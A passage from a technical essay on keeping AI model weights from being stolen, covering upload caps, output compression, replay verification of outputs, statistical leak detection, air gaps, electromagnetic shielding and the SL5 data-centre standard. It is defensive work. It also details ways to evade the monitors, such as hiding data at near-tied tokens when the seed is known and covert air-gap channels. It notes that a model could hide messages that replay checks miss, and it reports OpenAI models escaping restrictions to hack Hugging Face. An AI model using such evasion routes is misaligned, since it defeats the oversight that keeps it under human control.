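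The main U.S. legislation is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, company representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia already measures delays on more than 100,000 chips, so the claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain for the basic method, though it may have merit against an adversary who can extract keys.

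Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act does not require location checks based on signal timing. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, and that location checks by signal are only one of about four options. Periodic audits would also satisfy it, and they need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips back before the auditors arrive.

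## Limiting how much information leaves through the intended output

Checking a chip's location can show that it is in the right building, but the weights on it can still leave over the network. Cutting the network would prevent that, but it would also make the system useless. The wire in the sealed-computer example has to carry answers, so its capacity cannot be zero. An operator can still keep that capacity small and check that the answers on the wire are the ones the model produces.

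### A cap on outgoing data

Weights are far larger than most things that thieves steal from computers. In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that this might make them much easier to protect than emails or source code. If the cables out of a data centre can carry only a small amount each day, even an attacker who controls every computer inside needs a long time to copy the weights. In days, that time is

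T = M / (D × f),

where M is the size of the weights, D is the amount of data that leaves each day, and f is the fraction of that data the attacker can use. Behind a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights takes at least 100 days to leave. If the attacker can use only a tenth of the output, because the rest has to be genuine answers to customers, it takes 1,000.

With f set to 1, the bound follows from counting and holds against any attacker, provided that the device enforcing the cap can be trusted, no other channel is open, and M is the smallest size to which anyone can shrink the weights. A smaller f gives a longer time, but the bound then depends on an estimate of the attacker's skill.

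Whether a company can accept such a cap depends on how much text its customers want. Greenblatt's estimate starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that the most efficient training run uses about 20 tokens (word fragments) for every weight. A company that expects its best model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. The model's lifetime output should therefore be at most 100 times its training text, and may well be smaller. The argument is weaker for cheap models with many users, because companies train these on far more text than the rule suggests.

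Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 10¹⁴ bytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At about 17 bits per token, enough to pick any entry from a typical vocabulary, the books would be 17 times the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token they would be the same size as the weights, and at 0.1 bits a tenth of the size. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how far the operator can compress the output.

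Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that the method could fairly cheaply force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that compressing and restricting the output is a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee.

Much of what a model generates never needs to leave the facility. If it writes ten drafts and picks the best, the other nine can stay inside, as can most of its intermediate reasoning. Researchers who use the model heavily can work in an adjoining facility with its own cap on outgoing data. Greenblatt proposed enforcing the limit by splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independently built meters can count the same data, and by choosing cables that physically cannot carry data faster than a set rate.

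The AI company Anthropic says it uses such caps. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights, among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even after an attacker had compromised its systems. The draft SL5 standard also requires a physical cap.

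### Shrinking the weights

An attacker can also reduce the M in the formula. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to run, whereas a thief can accept a slow and expensive repair afterwards. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they describe as sixteenfold compression, although it is about fourteenfold. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens to restore it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

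Their estimate of up to a hundredfold has less support. It rests partly on Llama-3-70B, whose weights changed little when compressed to 0.1 bits each, but they did not test how well the compressed model performed. At 0.58 bits per weight, the small Qwen model's score fell clearly, to 48.4% on a test where random guessing would score 25%.

Brown and colleagues then modelled the theft of a system about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights, through 200,000 fake customer accounts. The number of accounts and the usable fraction of 10% are the highest values they considered plausible. With these values, their formula gives the following times.

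| What each user receives daily | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, the text-only theft has about a 0.25% chance of succeeding for the full weights and about an 83% chance for the compressed ones. The compression factor of 32 is optimistic for the thief because compressing the weights that much reduces the model's quality. At fourteenfold compression, the text-only theft would take about 430 days.

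The type of output matters even more than compression. A cap large enough for video gives the weights almost no protection, so an operator should let only text cross the boundary and use separate machines outside it to turn that text into speech or pictures.

Greenblatt also suggested periodically reshuffling the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

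### Compressing the output against a weaker model

Greenblatt's main proposal for lowering D uses a second, weaker model that the company can accept losing. One copy sits inside the boundary with the strong model and another sits outside. The strong model writes an answer, and the machine inside sends only the information that the machine outside needs to reconstruct the answer using its copy of the weak model.

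The technique is *arithmetic coding*, which gives short codes to likely text. If the weak model assigns a probability q to the next token, that token costs about

−log₂ q

bits. A token that the weak model considers 50% likely costs 1 bit. One that it considers 99% likely costs 0.014 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs 10. The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the less has to cross the boundary.

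In an early test for Greenblatt's article, Fabien Roger compressed the output of small models to below 1 bit per token, but thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on real chatbot conversations, using the open model Mistral-7B to compress them. This reduced the text to 18% of its original size, counted in tokens, compared with 77% for the standard program gzip. Small add-on sets of weights, each trained on one topic such as code or fiction, lowered the figure to 9%. When a program chose the add-on from the user's prompt alone, the figure was 10%.

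For Mistral's vocabulary, 9% is roughly 1.3 bits per token. At that rate, the eight billion books in Greenblatt's example would still be slightly larger than the weights, so the gain is large but well short of what Greenblatt hoped for.

An operator can compress the output further by giving up the exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, a strong Anthropic model, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. This reduced the compressed size from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original solutions' size. The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long, but they compressed less per character because the predictable phrases had gone.

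Their most extreme method sends ten bits per problem. Claude Haiku, a weaker model, attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because an identical copy of Haiku inside can generate the same ones. If the weights take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, an attacker who stole every answer would need 800 billion problems to get them out.

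On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku solved 23–72% on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones after receiving ten one-bit answers from Opus. In the control experiment, where Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19–67% and 6.5–36%, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its work, and very little from the ten bits, even though Opus had the correct solution when it answered. The method may improve as weak models learn to ask better questions, but so far it demonstrates a very narrow channel more than a way to deliver a strong model's abilities through one.

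Compression changes f as well as D. Ordinary text is mostly predictable, so an attacker who has to keep it readable can use only a small part of it. Compression removes the predictable part, and nearly every remaining bit could then carry stolen data. An operator who compresses the output should therefore set f to 1, instead of multiplying the smaller D by an earlier estimate of f. Compression makes a cap practical without guessing what the attacker can do.

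In practice, arithmetic coding also requires both copies of the weak model to compute exactly the same probabilities. A tiny discrepancy can make the outer machine decode one token wrongly, and every later token depends on that one. Computers running the same model often compute slightly different probabilities, which also makes it harder to check outputs for hidden data.

### Checking outputs by replay

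A compromised server can hide data in an answer that still reads naturally. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) limit this by relying on the fact that text generation is nearly deterministic once the source of its randomness is known.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the server picks a token at random, favouring high scores. A fixed procedure computes the random numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. One common method adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed therefore produce the same token. The check uses this in five steps.

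1. A trusted source supplies a random seed for each request, which the server running the model cannot choose or influence. A tamper-evident log records the prompt, the answer, the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server, which may sit behind an air gap, picks logged answers at random. Nobody outside it can predict which.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the full answer into its own trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, so checking typically runs three to ten times faster than generating.
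4. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that an uncompromised server would have chosen.
5. It compares this token with the one the server sent, and security staff investigate significant differences.

In the third step, the verifier follows the answer the server sent instead of generating a new one, because a new answer could differ at one word and then have nothing in common with the original. Checking a sample is enough to expose large-scale theft. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

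Some mismatches have an innocent cause: computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. The scores therefore differ very slightly from run to run, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on this map had only one continuation. For a Llama model on a machine they controlled, 99.8% did.

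The verifier therefore estimates the probability that rounding alone would have produced each token, and accepts the token if that probability is above a threshold. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed this scoring method in *DiFR* (2025) to catch providers who run a model incorrectly. It can detect within 300 tokens that someone has secretly reduced a model to 4-bit precision.

Verification limits how much data the server can hide in its output, whatever method it uses, even an unknown one. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the server can send at most log₂ k hidden bits there, or zero if only one token is acceptable. The sum over all positions is the most that can leave without detection. A second test classifies tokens that fall below the threshold as suspicious if they are among the model's top-ranked choices and as dangerous otherwise. This limits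 what a suspicious token can carry to about 3 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on two Llama and two Qwen open models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5% of what the tokens could carry if the server could choose any token freely, so f in the formula falls from 1 to below 0.005. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days to leave instead of about one.

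That figure assumes the thief must move the whole terabyte. With the fourteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues measured, 200 days becomes two weeks.

The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract says "< 10⁻²", which is 1% of tokens, while the list of contributions says 10⁻² per cent, which is 0.01%. The smaller number fits the paper's graphs, whose axes are in per cent. At 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token answers contain a flagged token, but at 1% nearly all do.

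The ceiling also requires that the verifier and the log be sound, that the attacker have no control over the seeds, that every outgoing message belong to a logged request, and that no side channel, such as message timing, be open. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted verifier, but for models the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

Replay also tests only whether the server ran the model faithfully. If the model has learned to hide messages in its answers, the trusted copy will produce the same messages and the check will pass. The method therefore protects against a thief who has taken over the server, but much less against a model that is itself the adversary.

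### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient thief can alter so few tokens that no single answer looks unusual. Rinberg and colleagues left the operator to decide how to combine the scores from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides a rule for combining them. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote both of the Rinberg papers.

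Counting mismatches is of little use because 41% to 87% of honest answers contain at least one, depending on the model. But rounding errors usually change which token wins only when two tokens are almost tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when the gap between them is wide. For each answer, the detector records whether any mismatch exceeds each of seven gap thresholds. The expected frequencies come from honest answers collected in advance.

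The detector then works like a gambler who starts with one dollar at each threshold and bets that wide mismatches will turn up more often than they do on an honest server. Suppose the honest rate is at most q. After each answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the bet, which the detector sets from earlier answers only. With q = 0.1 and the largest permitted bet, λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the money by 5.5 and its absence halves it. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

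The alarm sounds when the average of the seven fortunes reaches 200. Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a game with no expected profit has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200. Adding another 0.5% for the possibility that the honest rates were measured too low brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1% over an unlimited period. An operator can therefore check the result after every answer without exceeding that limit.

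Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on four open models. For each model, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by repeatedly drawing from a pool of 250 test answers. When the simulated attacker did not know the seed, the detector caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms.

For comparison, they also tried the classification proposed by Rinberg and colleagues, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule missed every attack made without the seed, yet it went off on every honest stream in that comparison. The stopping rule was not part of the original proposal, so the result shows a problem with per-token alarms and does not undermine the ceiling on capacity. It also helps settle the disputed false-alarm rate. In a second set of honest streams for Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% set off the alarm, about what we would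 expect if four of the 250 answers contained a dangerous token. If each of those four contained only one, the rate would be one in 13,000 tokens, or 0.008%, whereas a rate of 1% would have meant about 500 dangerous tokens.

An attacker who knows the seed can find the near-ties and hide data only there. Against such an attacker, detection depended heavily on the model. The table gives the share of streams the detector caught within 250 answers and the rate of hidden data in bits per token.

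| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. On honest servers, about 1.7% of their tokens mismatched, against roughly 0.5% for the other two, and more of these mismatches occurred at wide gaps. This extra noise makes an attacker's changes harder to detect. The rate may be higher because small rounding differences can send a token to different parts of the model, which makes the differences larger, but four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible.

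These results are a reason to keep the seed secret, for instance by choosing tokens on a separate machine that the model's server cannot inspect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seed would stay secret after a full compromise. Their false-alarm guarantee holds only if future prompts resemble those used for calibration. New kinds of customer or a change of hardware may require new measurements.

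### Bulk data and small secrets

The missed attacks were slow, which largely protects model weights because they are so large. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. OpenAI was generating around 100 billion words a day in early 2024, according to a statement by Sam Altman that Greenblatt cites. A thief using all of that output would have needed more than five years, and the model would have been worth little by then. A service ten times as large would cut the time to about 200 days, and compressing the weights would shorten it further.

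Leaking a 256-bit secret key at the same rate takes only about 8,500 tokens, which is a few dozen ordinary answers. The undetected streams from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens each, enough for eight such keys. No realistic cap on output would prevent this, because a service that could not send 8,500 tokens could hardly answer anyone. A cap would not protect passwords, private prompts or short passages of confidential text either.

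Stealing a small secret can also give an attacker access to a much larger one. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage service, and then needs only the key from the main data centre. The key is small enough to get out under the main data centre's upload limit, so the attacker would never have to send the terabyte of weights through it. An upload limit therefore protects the weights only if every other copy, including encrypted ones, has its own limit, or if the keys never enter a machine that an attacker could take over.

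A competitor can also train a new model on a large collection of an existing model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Replay doesn't detect this, because the weights never leave and every answer is genuine. The defences are limits on how much each customer may ask.

The size of an answer has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. A thousand words take up about six kilobytes whether they explain how to bake bread or how to attack a water plant.

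## Stopping leaks through radio, sound, heat and power lines

A data cap on the outgoing cable limits only what is sent through it. A running computer also gives off heat, radio waves and sound, and draws a varying current from the mains. Any of these can carry information to someone with a suitable instrument. An operator can weaken these channels, often by enormous factors, but cannot close all of them while the computer is running.

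### Why computing disturbs its surroundings

A chip stores a bit as electric charge and changes the bit by moving the charge. Billions of these movements add up to a current that rises and falls with the chip's workload, and a changing current produces magnetic fields and radio waves. The power supply and fans also respond to the load, adding hum and vibration.

Heat is the hardest to deal with, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer turns into it. Suppose an engineer seals a 1-kilowatt server in a case that lets no heat through. If the server weighs 40 kilograms and its metal takes about 500 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree, its temperature rises by

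1,000 / (40 × 500) = 0.05 °C per second,

or 3 degrees a minute. Starting at 25 °C, it reaches 85 °C in 20 minutes, and soon afterwards the chips have to slow down or stop. A plain metal case lets some heat out through its walls. A cube with half-metre sides has 1.5 square metres of surface, and still air carries off roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree of difference, so the walls settle at about 67 degrees above the room. Their temperature then depends on how hard the machine is working, and anyone with a thermometer can read it.

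An operator could run the server in thermal isolation for nearly three days by storing its heat in water. A tonne of water can absorb the server's whole heat output for 70 hours while warming from 25 to 85 °C. For a rack of AI chips drawing 100 kilowatts, the same water would last 42 minutes. A machine that runs continuously has to release its heat, so the builder can only limit how much information the heat flow reveals.

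### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap removes every network connection, wired or wireless, and with it nearly all the capacity an intruder normally uses. It is also stronger than a software rule against using the network, because it leaves no connection for a program to reach through a flaw in a filter. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after getting past restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Four services were compromised in all. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that air-gapped test environments may now be essential.

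A program on an isolated computer can still send data through the machine's physical emissions. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) collects demonstrations in which a nearby receiver picked up such signals. The table gives the rough distance for each kind of signal and the time it took to carry 256 bits, the length of a strong secret key.

| Medium | Distance | Time for 256 bits |
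|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 to 7 m | under 1 second to 4 minutes |
| Light | under 1 m to tens of metres | 2 to 100 seconds |
| Sound | 2 to 8 m | 2 seconds to half an hour |
| Low-frequency magnetic fields | up to 1.5 m | 6 to 50 seconds |
| Power line | length of the line | 30 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Vibration | about 2 m | over 8 minutes |
| Heat | 0.4 m | 32 hours or more |

At 256 bits per second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about a thousand years, so these channels mainly threaten keys and passwords. Some also work in both directions, so an outsider could send in a short command.

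The survey assumes that the malicious program is already on the machine and that nothing disturbs the signal, which makes its figures generous to the attacker, but in other respects they are too low. Many of the receivers were ordinary phones, and the survey notes that better equipment could pick up infrared light from security cameras from hundreds of metres away or more. The transmitters were single PCs, whereas an AI model running on thousands of chips could vary the load on all of them together. A defender should therefore treat the table as evidence that the channels exist, and base the limits on measurements of the actual building.

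### One-way links

A machine behind a complete air gap receives no new data and returns no answers. A *data diode* is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light sensor, and a single fibre joins them. Nothing can travel back through the fibre because the receiving side has no light source. This holds whatever software runs at either end, and an inspector can check it by examining the parts.

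What the diode protects depends on its direction. If it points inwards, prompts and data can enter, but neither the weights nor the answers can leave. If it points outwards, answers can leave, but nobody outside can send the system a command. A useful service needs traffic both ways, and two diodes in opposite directions amount to a two-way connection again.

The pair of diodes is still an improvement on an ordinary cable. On a normal network, the receiver acknowledges each message, and a program can hide data in the timing of these replies. With two diodes, no acknowledgement crosses the incoming link, so the operator can limit traffic on the outgoing link and count everything that leaves. However, a sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to send extra copies in case some are lost.

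RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built around such diodes, strict partitions and formally verified rules for passing data between the parts. They would run finished models but not train new ones. RAND says they could be built now with existing technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer and Young made similar choices by starting from the losses to prevent and discarding every feature the task did not need. Their data centre has no networking and few people on site, and its users must tolerate delays and interruptions. They saw "limited upside" in the usual approach of adding controls to general-purpose computers.

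### Metal walls

A *Faraday cage* is a closed shell of conducting material. A radio wave hitting the shell drives currents in the metal, whose fields largely cancel the wave on the far side. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power, so 100 dB is a factor of ten billion.

How well a wall absorbs depends on the frequency. A field fades to about 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB, over a distance called the *skin depth*,

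δ = √(ρ / πfμ),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. For copper, δ is about 0.065 millimetres at 1 megahertz and 9 millimetres at 50 hertz. A copper sheet 2 millimetres thick therefore absorbs more than 250 dB at 1 megahertz, in theory, but less than 2 dB at 50 hertz. In a real enclosure, the door seams and the holes for cables and cooling leak long before the thickness of the metal becomes the limit.

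The weak absorption at low frequencies explains why Park and colleagues list magnetic signals as a way past Faraday cages. But their statement that such fields bypass metal shields is too sweeping, since thick steel and special magnetic alloys do weaken them. The magnetic field of a small source also falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the observer from 1 metre to 10 metres away weakens the signal by 60 dB. A guarded strip of empty land around the source can therefore weaken these signals more than a metal wall does.

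Governments have dealt with this problem since the Second World War, when American engineers found that a component of a teleprinter encryption machine leaked information by radio. The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses the codename *TEMPEST* both for spying on such emissions and for the standards that protect against it. Engineers protect equipment through distance, shielding, filtering and masking. They also keep "red" equipment, which handles secrets in readable form, apart from "black" equipment, which handles only encrypted or harmless data. Some of the standards are public, but the NSA's listening methods are secret, so a private company that meets the standards cannot easily tell how much safety margin they leave against the best eavesdroppers.

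### Power, sound and heat

A metal wall needs an opening for the power cable, and the current in that cable varies with the computation. A filter can smooth out the fast variations but not the slow ones, because the supply must eventually provide all the energy the machine uses, even if a battery delays this.

To hide the slow variations, the operator uses masking, Lampson's remedy for covert channels. A heater uses whatever power the computer does not, so the two together always draw, say, 1 kilowatt. The total heat also stays constant. The heater reacts with a slight delay, which leaves brief ripples for the filter to remove. The method uses full power even when the computer is idle, and it adds the heater's controller to the trusted base.

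Some secure sites ban loudspeakers, but according to Park and colleagues, fans, disks and power supplies can also produce sound that carries data. Solid-state drives and liquid cooling remove some of these sources, and heavy walls and soft mountings weaken the sound from the rest. Building rules usually rate walls by how well they muffle speech, so a good rating is weak evidence that a room blocks ultrasound or floor vibration.

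Heat carries data slowly, and an engineer can slow it further by passing the cooling loop through a large mass of water. With a tonne of water, a minute of full load raises the temperature by only 0.014 °C. A good thermometer can still detect that, so the channel remains open, but a program sending one bit a minute would need more than four hours to leak a 256-bit key and 15 million years to leak a terabyte.

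### People and media

A person carrying a memory card out the door can move data far faster than any of these channels. A card that weighs less than a gram can hold a terabyte, so carrying it out in one minute moves data at about 130 gigabits per second.

People can also carry malicious software across an air gap on USB drives. Infected drives are one suspected route for Stuxnet, the program that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility around 2010, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* notes that they have also infected systems on military bases and the International Space Station. Employees who find a drive may plug it in out of curiosity or a wish to help. The same work adds that an attacker separated from the target by an air gap gets no feedback and can only carry out attacks planned in advance. This is less reassuring if the adversary is an AI system inside the gap, because it can adapt its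 plan without outside instructions.

Searching people and banning personal devices can keep most storage media out, but no search can find what somebody remembers. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but a person can memorise a 256-bit key as 24 words from a list of 2,048, and may be able to explain the idea behind a new training method in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on staff's remote work, travel and communication.

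### How much still gets through

For a channel with limited signal power and random background noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the capacity:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the frequency range in use), S is the signal power that reaches the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same range.

Suppose that a shielded machine can signal over a bandwidth of 1 megahertz, and that at the closest point an observer can reach, the signal is 40 dB below the noise. S/N is then 0.0001, and

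C = 1,000,000 × log₂(1.0001) ≈ 144 bits per second.

The signal is ten thousand times weaker than the noise, but a receiver can still recover it by averaging many repetitions if the signal's pattern is known. Another 20 dB of shielding reduces S/N to 0.000001 and the capacity to about 1.4 bits per second. The next table adds two cases with little or no shielding.

| Signal compared with noise | Capacity | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB |
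|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB above | 13.3 million bits/s | 0.02 milliseconds | 7 days |
| 20 dB above | 6.7 million bits/s | 0.04 milliseconds | 14 days |
| 40 dB below | 144 bits/s | 1.8 seconds | 1,760 years |
| 60 dB below | 1.4 bits/s | 3 minutes | 176,000 years |

When the signal is strong, 20 dB of shielding only halves the capacity. Once the signal is well below the noise, capacity is nearly proportional to signal power, so the same 20 dB cuts it by a factor of 100. Adding a layer to a good shield may therefore reduce capacity by a much larger factor than installing a modest shield where there was none.

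Even so, the whole key leaks in three minutes. The builder would have to add about 53 dB more to stretch that to a year. For a secret this small, it is usually cheaper to replace the key every minute, as long as the old key no longer unlocks anything.

These capacities hold only for the S and N that the threat model allows. An observer who gets ten times closer to a distant radio source receives 100 times the power, and a directional antenna can shut out much of the noise. Physics does set a floor, because every warm object gives off radio noise. At radio frequencies, a receiver whose noise corresponds to a temperature T needs at least

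kT ln 2

of received energy for each bit, the same as Landauer's price for erasing one. To hold the leak to one bit per second against a perfect receiver at room temperature, the power reaching it must therefore stay below 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ watts. If a 1-kilowatt machine could turn all its power into radio waves, that would take a reduction of 235 dB. Real machines radiate only a small part of their power, but a builder who relies on this has to establish how small that part is for the worst program the machine could run.

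An operator who has a capacity limit for each channel can add them up to get a limit for the whole machine. Shielding can therefore limit total capacity under a stated threat model, but that limit is never zero, and it leaves out any channel that nobody thought to measure.

### The SL5 design

The May 2026 version of the SL5 standard is the fullest published design that combines these barriers for an entire AI laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and so far it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Besides preventing theft, the standard is meant to contain the risk of losing control of AI systems and so buy time for alignment research, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, Foresight Institute's profile of the project's leader.

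Every machine with access to protected information sits in a *Red Zone*, a closed shell of walls, floor and ceiling built to the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. A Red Zone has soundproofing, radio shielding and its own power conditioning. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through double interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies have limited ability to vet their staff and may need the government's help to do it adequately.

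The standard requires the shielded racks around the weights to provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, because foreign states can extract information from a computer's emissions and because an advanced model might vary those emissions on purpose to communicate. In the table above, 100 dB is the difference between the top and bottom rows. An emission that could carry out a terabyte in a week without shielding would take 176,000 years from inside such a rack, not counting the room's shielding. The requirement doesn't cover frequencies below 1 kilohertz, where thin metal works worst. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether every rack needs the full specification or a reduced one would be enough.

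The weight enclaves inside the Red Zones each have a hardware cap on outgoing data. To stay under it, operators can combine many results into one, or have the model send out only an experiment's plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. Where the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, the standard calls for other controls. The standard lists the size of the cap as an open question, so nobody can yet calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

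Because the whole network is air-gapped, a model inside could not serve customers directly over the internet. New data enters through physically separate staging areas, where software screens it for content designed to manipulate AI models. The paper acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

### Training at several sites

The largest training runs may need more power than one site can supply, but the standard forbids direct network links between enclaves at different sites, and it does not resolve this conflict. Two sites training one model together have to keep exchanging updates. In the simplest method, an update contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. A link fast enough for the updates is therefore also fast enough for an attacker to steal the weights. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, sending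 a single 2-terabyte update would take 200 days.

The standard allows larger transfers on encrypted disks under physical guard. Couriers could carry an update each day, which might be enough for training methods that combine the sites' work only occasionally, but not for those that do so every few seconds. Encrypting a fast link between the enclaves would stop an eavesdropper on the route, but not an attacker who controls a machine at one end, which is the threat the cap is meant to address. Thiergart and colleagues name training across sites as a key open question.

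### Timing, and where AI-run experiments execute

The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for American laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches it. Lower levels are much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to twelve months to protect against organised crime and insiders. Shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years, so a laboratory that waits until it needs SL5 to start on them will get it too late.

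Automated research also affects the layout. A model that invents experiments writes more new code than people can review before it runs. The enclaves admit only tested and signed code, so the standard has these experiments run elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Code that escapes this confinement still has no internet connection and no direct access to the protected weights, but it can reach other researchers' work and other experiments. Metal walls do not separate programs running in the same room. When experiments share a processor, their separation depends on the hardware and the software that divides it between them.

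## Proving that a program cannot affect others on the same machine

Operating systems try to keep programs apart by giving each one its own region of memory and requiring permission to use files or devices. A proof can show whether this separation holds against a program written to defeat it, at least if the operating system is small enough. In 2013, researchers proved that the separation holds for a kernel called seL4, except for leaks through timing, which they were still working to rule out in 2026.

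### Noninterference

Rules about who may open which file do not prevent every leak. The service in Lampson's file-lock example only reads files, so it breaks no such rule, but it still sends out a stream of bits. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined security by a program's effect on other programs. In SRI's summary, one program is *noninterfering* with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later observes.

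Their formal version treats the computer as a machine that moves from state to state as programs issue commands. Let w be any sequence of commands from two programs, High and Low. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without High's commands, and out(w) what Low sees after the machine has run w from its starting state. High does not interfere with Low if

out(w) = out(purge(w)), for every sequence w.

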